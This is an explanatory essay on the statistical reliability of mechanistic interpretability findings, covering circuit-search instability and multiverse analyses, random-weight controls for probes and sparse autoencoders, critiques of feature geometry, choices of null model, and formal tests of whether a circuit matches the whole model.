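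To see how this affects the circuits, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random, with replacement, from the original one, and repeated the search on each. This procedure, called the bootstrap, imitates collecting a new sample. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their edges.

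Circuits from newly generated datasets were more alike, with an average index of 0.790. This is odd, because the bootstrap is supposed to estimate how much results vary between fresh samples. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits others, so it contains less information than a new dataset of the same size. The bootstrap figure of 0.561 may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change on new prompts.

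The choice of settings could matter more. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of the search in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the task with years, one configuration found a circuit of 28 edges and another found one of ten. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, so they shared only three edges. Yet the two circuits performed almost equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts.

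The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from the name task, where circuits of six and nine edges appear to have shared a single edge. At least one of these circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts. The search had not found a good circuit there, so the low overlap is weak evidence about whether the model has several mechanisms.

In one experiment, researchers altered the inputs to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to each token's representation, and the circuits they found changed with the amount of noise. Small and large disturbances may travel through different parts of a network, in which case each circuit describes how the network responds to a different size of disturbance.

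### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a less worrying explanation for such variation. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands based on their frequency in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five open language models from the Pythia family, which gave 75 circuits.

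Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, since even repeated searches within one frequency band gave quite different circuits. Circuits from the same band did overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. If the researchers had looked only at structure, they might have concluded from this gap that the models process rare and common words differently.

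| Model size (parameters) | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

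The last two columns come from a test of what the structural differences do. The researchers started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, added edges they describe as specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the condition the edges were added for, whereas edges that handled rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words.

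This test may be weaker than it looks. The gains match the entire gap between the core and full circuits, but a separate analysis found that edges unique to one condition contributed almost nothing. The added edges therefore seem to include some shared by two, three or four conditions, which would unsurprisingly help in other conditions.

The researchers also ran a test that does not depend on how they classified the edges. They performed interchange interventions on the full models, using pairs of prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This suggests that the models use interchangeable representations for rare and common words.

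The researchers also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when two exist. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these networks, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Pairs of circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for pairs for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

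Their results also show how much the scoring method can matter. One method tests a circuit by keeping only its selected edges. A more lenient method keeps every output of any component with at least one selected edge. In the largest model, switching to the lenient method raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. A researcher could therefore judge the same edges nearly useless or nearly complete, depending on the method.

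The choice of ablation also affected significance. In a follow-up on subject–verb agreement, circuits in the 410-million-parameter model did 1.9 percentage points better on their own band, with a corrected p-value of 0.023. The advantage was not significant when the researchers used zeros or averages as replacement values. However, when they compared the methods directly, they found no significant difference between them after correction, so the results do not establish that the advantage was an artefact of the original ablation.

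That test could not have reached five sigma. With three searches per band, there were only 216 ways to shuffle the band labels, so the smallest possible uncorrected p-value was 1/216, or about 0.005.

### Fifteen thousand versions of one analysis

Mahale varied more choices at once, using GPT-2 small and the name task. The study crossed seven ways of scoring edges, seven types of ablation, up to four kinds of altered input, four metrics, three cut-offs, two versions of the prompts and five seeds, with every option taken from published software. One scoring method crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit; in the rest, no edges passed the cut-off.

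The study's main question was whether these circuits would support the same written claim. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

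F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum covers all the statements.

The flip rate was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41 per cent of analyses, was that the behaviour is located in many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 per cent, contradicted this for the same model and task, locating the behaviour in a few components, mainly in the late layers.

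No single choice accounted for most of the disagreement. If every analyst used the same metric, the flip rate would still be 59.4 per cent, and fixing any other single choice would leave it between 70 and 73 per cent. Although the metric affected the claims most, it explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the circuits' size. Ablation type and altered input together explained 79 per cent of that variation.

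Differences in circuit size make the headline figures hard to interpret. The median Jaccard index was only 0.04, but the circuits ranged from ten edges to 10,000. If a ten-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, the index is 0.001, even though the two don't conflict. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statements, the flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent. That is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens, and it is still high for a document that regulators are supposed to rely on.

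Circuit size even reversed the comparison with chance. Overall, the discovered circuits had a higher flip rate than random sets of edges of the same sizes, which was 67.7 per cent. But a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every component in the model and always produces the same statement, which makes random circuits look stable. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones flipped 27.5 per cent of the time and the random ones 42.3 per cent. The search therefore does better than chance, but an analyst who looked only at the pooled figures would have concluded the opposite.

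### One mechanism or several?

The three studies agree that a single search does not identify *the* circuit for a task, but they interpret the variation differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats the differences as largely harmless, because a network has redundant pathways and the search picks among them somewhat arbitrarily. Mahale replies that the circuits in the larger grid behaved differently, so they cannot be different descriptions of one mechanism.

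Mahale's evidence is that circuits tended to be right on different examples. Two circuits agreed on whether they got an example right 60.3 per cent of the time. Some agreement is inevitable, however. If two circuits are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

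It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value in Mahale's study was 0.015.

However, a kappa near zero does not show that the mechanisms differ. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. If the test was to choose between two names, that is chance accuracy, and the outputs of two circuits at chance will be unrelated whatever the model does. Even among accurate circuits, two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could fail on different examples because they lack different edges.

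The agreement figures in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* have a similar weakness. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, which may be close to what their accuracy alone would produce. The swaps between frequency bands are better evidence for a shared mechanism, but they cover only one kind of variation. Nobody has shown that the circuits Mahale obtained with different metrics and ablations are interchangeable.

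Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, where limited data or noisy approximations make the search return different circuits, from non-identifiability, where several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. More prompts and better approximations can reduce instability but cannot remove non-identifiability. Their measurements are consistent with both.

A useful next experiment would be to discard from Mahale's grid every circuit that fails to reproduce the model's behaviour, then test whether the remaining circuits can substitute for one another. If the disagreement mostly disappeared, much of the 73.2 per cent would reflect poor circuits. If it persisted, claims about where a behaviour happens would be in more serious doubt.

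### What counts as one meaning

Sometimes the most important choice is a definition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued in the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning. The usual view is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Cammarata judged that about 70 per cent of 500 neurons sampled from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, had one main meaning.

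If the neurons were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about two percentage points. The estimate would then be roughly nine or ten standard errors above one half, so the claim that most neurons have one main meaning would be statistically secure. But Cammarata and Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, disagree about what should count as one meaning, and a larger sample would not settle that.

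Analysts can disagree about how many meanings a neuron has. Extracts from the essay on the blog thezvi describe a neuron that responded to "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and treats such a neuron as having one main function with related offshoots. Another analyst could reasonably count two or three meanings, because someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict a response to "do it yourself".

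If a stricter judge reclassified a quarter of the neurons that Cammarata counted as having one meaning, the share would fall from 70 per cent to 52.5 per cent, a change of more than eight standard errors. Sampling 50,000 neurons would reduce the standard error to a fifth of a percentage point but would not reduce this disagreement.

The same applies to his preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model. He reports that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (presumably counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. According to the blog, this should not be read as a rise from an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent, because the two figures measure different things.

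Cammarata has grounds for his broader explanations. He realised that a famous neuron in an image model, which seemed to respond to both cats and cars, was detecting a V shape. Another neuron, in a language model, responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words there too. These discoveries are good evidence that researchers have sometimes given up too early.

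A determined person can find a common theme in many lists of unrelated items. A fairer test would be to fix the description of each neuron, then have a different person use it to predict which new texts will activate the neuron. Judges could also review sets of examples without knowing which sets mix examples from two neurons. If they often found "one meaning" in the mixed sets, the definition of "one meaning" would be too loose.

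### Limiting the choices or reporting them

Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis plan before seeing the results. It prevents a researcher from quietly changing the metric after a disappointing result, and makes failures visible. In a 2026 post, for example, an interpretability researcher reported two failed predictions. Mahale registered the decision rules and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One of the registered hypotheses, that the claims would be just as stable as those from random circuits, was false.

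A registered analysis can still be a poor one. Mahale planned to compare how often circuits led to different written claims with how often they behaved differently. The gap passed the registered threshold overall but not at six of the ten circuit sizes, which undermines the planned result. Mahale reported both results, which is more useful than reporting either alone.

Pre-registration is also harder to enforce in interpretability than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years and produces new data. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and dated the finished paper 12 August. When a study can be this quick, a dishonest researcher could run it first and register it afterwards, and even an honest one may already know how the model behaves. Registration is more convincing when the test uses a model that nobody has examined in this way. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but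 had not run it when the paper appeared.

Another remedy is to run every defensible analysis and report the full range of results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Mahale proposes that official documents accept a claim only if at least 80, 90 or 95 per cent of defensible analyses support it, depending on the tolerance. In the study, 41 per cent of analyses supported the most common claim. Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which metric is right, but somebody still has to decide which analyses are defensible. An analyst could pass by leaving out analyses that don't support the claim, or by making the claim vague. For example, almost any analysis would support the claim that "some attention heads contribute to this behaviour", but it would be of little use to the regulator.

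The percentages also give every combination equal weight, although some may be much better than others. They are not probabilities that a claim is true, and Mahale rightly calculates no p-values across the grid, since the combinations are not a random sample. The grid's main benefit is to show readers which choices a conclusion depends on.

Méloux and colleagues suggest the smaller step of rerunning the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and reporting the average Jaccard index. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. A high value would not rule out bias, because a search with a bad metric can find the same misleading circuit every time. The computing time depends on the method. ACDC needed about 736 GPU hours for the 75 circuits in the copying study, so 100 repetitions per circuit would often be impractical.

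Testing a circuit on held-out data takes relatively little work. It protects against a circuit that works only on the prompts used to find it, but not against a misleading ablation or metric. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* divided 1,500 prompts per condition into 1,050 for finding the circuit, 225 for choosing the cut-off and 225 for the final test. The cut-off was chosen using only the control condition, so the researchers could not tune it to favour a particular frequency band.

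### Auditing and the freedom to explore

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose checking claims continuously after publication. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of individual results on a public platform, and turn the lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would track each claim's evidence and assumptions, and alert the claim's followers if an assumption proved false. Their motivating case is two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how networks do group arithmetic. A third paper partly reconciled the two explanations.

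Researchers already do some of this work, but often where few people will find it. For instance, after the name-task circuit was published, a researcher re-examined it with another method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but posted this result as a comment on a forum.

The proposal is plausible but untested. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered users, and checking other people's work brings little prestige. They hope that public portfolios of reviews will help. A platform would also not resolve the disagreements described above. It could record that analysts used different metrics for two circuits, but its users would still have to decide whether the difference matters.

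The main objection to stricter standards is that researchers need freedom to explore. A researcher who does not yet know what a network is doing has to try different prompts, change the metric when it gives strange results, and follow up on surprises. If she had to register each step, she would probably discover less. Cammarata found the V-shape explanation by looking again at familiar images, not by testing a planned hypothesis.

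Lan and colleagues accept that flexibility has been good for the field so far. They say guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, not a checklist that certifies a study as correct. This would help, but minimum requirements that are sensible for a final test could still be a nuisance early in a project.

A researcher can use separate data for exploration and confirmation, as in a search over features. She can try all 32 analyses, and any others she likes, on one set of sentence templates. When she has a mechanism in mind, she writes down one analysis and one prediction and tests them once on new templates. If the prediction fails, she can return to exploring, but she will need another set of new templates for the next test.

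In psychology this can double the cost of a study, but a language model researcher can often write more templates in an afternoon. She still needs to justify her choice of metric and ablation.

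## Untrained networks that pass the same tests

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what emotions the people were feeling. They compared the signal in each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) during the photographs with the signal during rest. They tested 8,064 voxels at p < 0.001, and 16 passed, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

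Chance alone should produce about eight such voxels. Finding 16 is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share noise, which makes false positives cluster. No voxels passed when the researchers controlled the false discovery rate or the familywise error rate, even at 25 per cent. A five-sigma threshold would also have been strict enough, since it allows only about 0.002 false positives on average across 8,064 tests.

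In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues report that 67 of 260 relevant articles in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

Interpretability researchers can run a check like the fMRI scan of a dead salmon by applying their methods to a network with random weights. Some results remain statistically significant in such a network even after correction for multiple comparisons, because they were tested against the wrong null hypothesis.

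### A probe on random weights

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences from IMDb through a version of BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. They averaged each sentence's token vectors and looked for signs of its sentiment (positive or negative). Several of the main directions in which the averages varied correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences it wasn't trained on better than chance.

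Some of those correlations may be flukes like the salmon's, since there were many directions to test. The probe's success probably has another cause. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and starts from the same vector every time the word appears. If v(w) is the vector for word w, and w makes up a share s(w) of the text, the average vector entering the first layer is roughly the sum of s(w) × v(w) over all the words. A linear probe with coefficients a then computes

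score = Σ s(w) × (a · v(w)),

which is a weighted word count. Training the probe amounts to finding coefficients that give "awful" a negative weight and "wonderful" a positive one. The later layers scramble the vectors but need not destroy this information.

The null hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to sentiment is therefore false even for a random network. With enough reviews, the probe's result would also survive a Bonferroni correction and meet a five-sigma threshold. But researchers who probe a trained model usually want to know whether it has *learned* to represent sentiment, which this test can't show.

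Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for other methods. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer, can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods that use interventions to match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm can, in general, find matches in random networks.

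The remedy they test is to repeat the whole analysis on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

Each of three tasks compared a trained model with 20 random networks. When BERT had to classify film reviews, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. In the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random networks for this task kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, which already contained some geographical information. The trained model's final layers still did better than these networks.

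With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained one at a layer, the result for that layer is not significant at 0.05. Reaching significance after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks, and reaching five sigma would require about 3.5 million. The negative result for sentiment is therefore weak evidence that BERT's training added nothing, especially since the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

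In the geographical task, the final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. With only 20 random networks, the counting formula cannot give a p-value below 0.048. Reading the result as 25 sigma assumes that the scores of random networks follow a normal curve that far from the mean, which 20 networks are too few to confirm.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

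Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on SAEs. They used the open Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five variants of each:

| Variant | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
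| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Fresh random noise for every token | Trained |

In the noise control, a word has a different vector each time it appears, so an SAE has no consistent words to find.

Their main measure was an automated interpretability score. A language model read passages in which a feature fired strongly and wrote an explanation of what the feature detects. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. For each SAE, they scored 100 randomly chosen features.

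The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to those for the noise control. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both kinds of network about equally well. One feature from a fully re-randomised network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It consistently detected only that token, but the automated explanation was that it detected people or entities with authority over something.

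The two kinds of network differed in how widely their features fired. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token w. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks it stayed low. Some features of the largest trained model fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the random networks, explanations tended to get worse as features fired more widely.

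Another common measure is how much of a model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. Heap and colleagues point out that this is meaningful only for the trained model, because a random network predicts text badly either way.

The researchers have since narrowed their conclusions. In the first version, they suggested that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the latest version, presented at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations. They explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

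The narrower claim fits the data better. An average over 100 features can hide a few interesting ones, and the entropy results suggest that trained models have some. The interpretability scores also didn't reflect a difference in quality between SAEs. In Pythia-1B, a much smaller SAE had similar scores even though it reconstructed the activations clearly less well. Scoring 10,000 features instead of 100 would make the averages more precise but wouldn't make the score more sensitive to learning.

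### Random directions in a trained network

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomise the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stays frozen at random values. In one version, for example, the SAE cannot learn its feature directions, so it can only learn when to use the random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives these scores:

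| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property from few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The frozen versions of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) preserved the model's predictions somewhat less well, so training the whole SAE had some benefit. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance.

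Random directions also undermined a prominent result about how language models arrange concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model. They found that hierarchically related concepts are orthogonal in the sense that, for example, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". They also found that the members of a simple category form a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The paper won a best-paper award at a 2024 workshop and was selected for a talk at ICLR 2025.

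In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, presented at the same conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued that these patterns appear almost everywhere. They ran the original code on emotions and found that joy was at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They found the same geometry for nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and for animal categories after replacing the model's trained output vectors with random ones.

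The explanation lies partly in a step called whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, this can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues give an example with six tokens, a to f. Suppose their vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and let a be a type of blegg called a "lant". If the vector for blegg is the average (a + b + c)/3, then

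blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

(Their version uses the sum instead of the average, and the sum would give −2.) The average gives zero for any three tokens, so the orthogonality comes from the calculation and not from anything the model has learned about bleggs.

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its vectors exactly perpendicular. But in n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 2,048 dimensions, that standard deviation is about 0.022, so almost any two directions will look perpendicular on a plot.

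If the null hypothesis were that every angle is equally likely, 957 nearly perpendicular concepts would give an extremely small p-value. A more useful null hypothesis would be that real hierarchies are no closer to perpendicular than invented ones. Golechha and colleagues mostly compare plots, so real hierarchies may still differ in some subtler way, but orthogonality alone is not evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy.

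### Choosing a null hypothesis

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network "a very low bar". They propose that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate and test it against stated alternatives. A researcher would first specify which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation she allows, and how she measures errors. The best explanation e is the one that minimises

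L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the error. For the task with Mary and John, the questions might be how much Mary's lead changes when she ablates each head, the allowed explanations might be circuits of up to 26 heads, and the error might be a difference in logits. Her search then returns an estimate of the best circuit, and she should report its uncertainty. If the best circuit is non-identifiable, in the sense described earlier, several incompatible circuits might all beat a random network.

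This is a proposal about how to frame the problem. It leaves the choice of questions to the researcher, and the tests in the paper use only random networks as the alternative. Other alternatives rule out different mistakes:

| Null model | What stays the same | What rejecting it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network, its activations and the number of examples | The method only fitted noise |
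| Random directions of matched norm (length) | The trained network and the size of the change | Any change of that size would have had the same effect |
| Random weights | The architecture, the inputs and the method | The inputs and architecture explain the result without training |
| Random circuits of matched size | The trained network and the number of components | Any circuit of that size would have done as well |
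| A trained model without the behaviour | The architecture, the inputs and the effects of general training | Ordinary training produces the result whether or not the model has the behaviour |

Shuffling labels would detect a probe that had memorised its examples, but a probe on a BERT with random weights can pass that test without memorising them. Random directions in activation space are another null model, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a direction chosen uniformly at random may be one the network barely uses. A fairer control draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations. If researchers searched for the direction they are testing, they also have to search equally widely among the random ones.

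The result of a comparison with a random-weight network depends on which weights the researcher randomises and how. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geographical task, tests what the later layers add to them. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised networks resembled trained ones more closely than networks at step 0 did. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights and re-randomising preserves that change. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its step-0 version could therefore mistake a change in scale for a learned computation.

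Random circuits are used in the formal tests of whether a circuit matches the whole model. A trained model without the behaviour is often the most informative control, but it can be hard to find. For the name task, it could be an earlier checkpoint of the same model that has learned to supply a name but chooses Mary and John equally often. If some of its heads already copied names as well as the final model's Name Mover Heads do, copying alone could not explain the final model's success. But the checkpoint would differ from the final model in many other ways, so the comparison would not isolate a single cause.

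### Eighty per cent against 50 or 78

Suppose a probe on a trained model correctly classifies 80 per cent of 1,000 new film reviews, half of them positive. If it were guessing, its accuracy would be 50 per cent with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the result is 19 sigma above chance. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on a random network, and it classifies 78 per cent of another 1,000 reviews correctly. The standard error of the difference is

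√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000),

or 1.8 points, so the trained model is only 1.1 sigma ahead. The probe has found information about sentiment, but she has no good evidence that training put it there.

With 100,000 reviews in each test, the trained model would beat guessing by 190 sigma, and its two-point lead over this random network would reach 11 sigma. But the researcher wants to compare the trained model with random networks in general. Suppose their accuracies average 78 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points caused by their different weights. The trained model is then 1.3 standard deviations above the average, and more reviews won't change that. If three of 20 random networks reach 80 per cent, the counting formula gives p = 4/21, or 0.19. She needs more random networks to improve this comparison.

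### When the random network is right

The salmon's active voxels were false positives, because a dead brain does not respond to photographs. A probe that finds sentiment in a randomly initialized BERT, however, may be correct, because the reviews differ in their words and the activations preserve those differences. The "Stark" feature also accurately describes what the random network's activations contain, even though its automated explanation is wrong.

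Heap and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of features, most of them zero, and each column of D is the direction for one feature. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The features in z are the same as before but have different directions, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and in experiments with artificial data, small random networks with such steps made even unstructured noise look sparser. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the architecture rather than the text. Heap and colleagues do not determine which matters more.

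A finding can be true even if the trained network does no better than random networks on the test, but it supports a more limited claim. A researcher can still say that a layer contains information about sentiment, but not that the model learned to represent it there. The model might also depend on information that a random network would have preserved equally well. For example, a probe may identify words no better from a trained model's early layer than from a random one, but the trained model could not classify a review's sentiment without that information.

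Ablating the trained model can test whether it uses the information. Random weights are a poor control for that experiment because a random network cannot do the task even before ablation. Removing random directions from the trained model is a better control.

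## Testing whether a circuit matches the whole model

If a circuit carries out a task, it should do the task about as well as the whole model when researchers ablate everything else, and the model should fail at the task when they ablate the circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., NeurIPS 2024) turns these expectations into five statistical tests and applies them to six circuits. In three of the tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a stricter significance threshold makes them easier to pass.

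### Tests that assume a good circuit

The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the model's on each prompt. For the task with Mary and John, the score is Mary's lead in logits. The null hypothesis is that each outperforms the other about half the time:

|P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1.

The statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half. If this distance is too large, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis that the circuit and the model are equivalent. The test ignores the size of each win, so a circuit that always scores a thousandth of a logit below the model fails, while one that scores far above it on some inputs and far below it on others can pass. The test also cannot handle ties, because a perfect copy of the model never outscores the model and so has a win share of zero.

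The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores still vary with the intact model's scores. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are independent. The test statistic, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, can detect nonlinear as well as linear relationships. Shi and colleagues shuffle the model's scores among the prompts and count how often the shuffled data give a larger value. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the rest of the model still holds information relevant to the task.

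The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. It measures the average change in score when the researcher removes one edge. For comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis for each of the circuit's edges is that, in over 90 per cent of comparisons, removing it changes the score more than removing a random added edge does. If they reject this hypothesis for any edge after a Bonferroni correction, they conclude that the circuit has unnecessary edges.

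### Tests against random circuits

In the other two tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues build 100 random circuits by joining random paths from the model's input to its output until each circuit reaches a chosen size. They measure faithfulness by the average squared difference between a circuit's scores and the model's.

The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the proposed circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90 per cent of the time. Rejecting it at the 0.05 level requires the circuit to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. For the partial necessity test, the null hypothesis is that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one at most 90 per cent of the time. In both tests, rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence in favour of the circuit.

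A circuit that beats all 100 random circuits has a p-value of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is about four sigma. If the same circuit beat 143 out of 143, the result would reach five sigma, though the circuit would be no better and the researcher would only have used a little more computing time.

### Results for six circuits

Two of the circuits are synthetic. Researchers know the correct circuit in each case because the models were built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One reverses a sequence and the other calculates what share of the tokens are "x". Researchers discovered the other four circuits in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. Both come from small transformers. The circuits for the name task and for completing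 a range of years come from GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Share of inputs where it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Identical by design | Pass | Pass (p = 1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (p = 0.669) | Pass |
| Name task | 24% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Fail |
| Range of years | 7% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.000) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (p = 0.01) | Unclear |

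The results on the synthetic circuits suggest that the tests can identify a good circuit, although Shi and colleagues could not run the equivalence test on them because of the ties. The result for the docstring circuit is unclear. In the main text they count it as passing, but in the appendix they report that fewer than half its edges differ significantly from random ones, and they list only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing.

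Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the year circuit and about a fifth from the name circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

The discovered circuits did much better against random ones. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30 per cent. But faithfulness is an imperfect measure. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two equal-sized circuits can score higher on it.

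Ablating any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. This was no longer true of the docstring circuit when the random circuits came from the whole model. For the names and years circuits, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from altered sentences, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues therefore concluded that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

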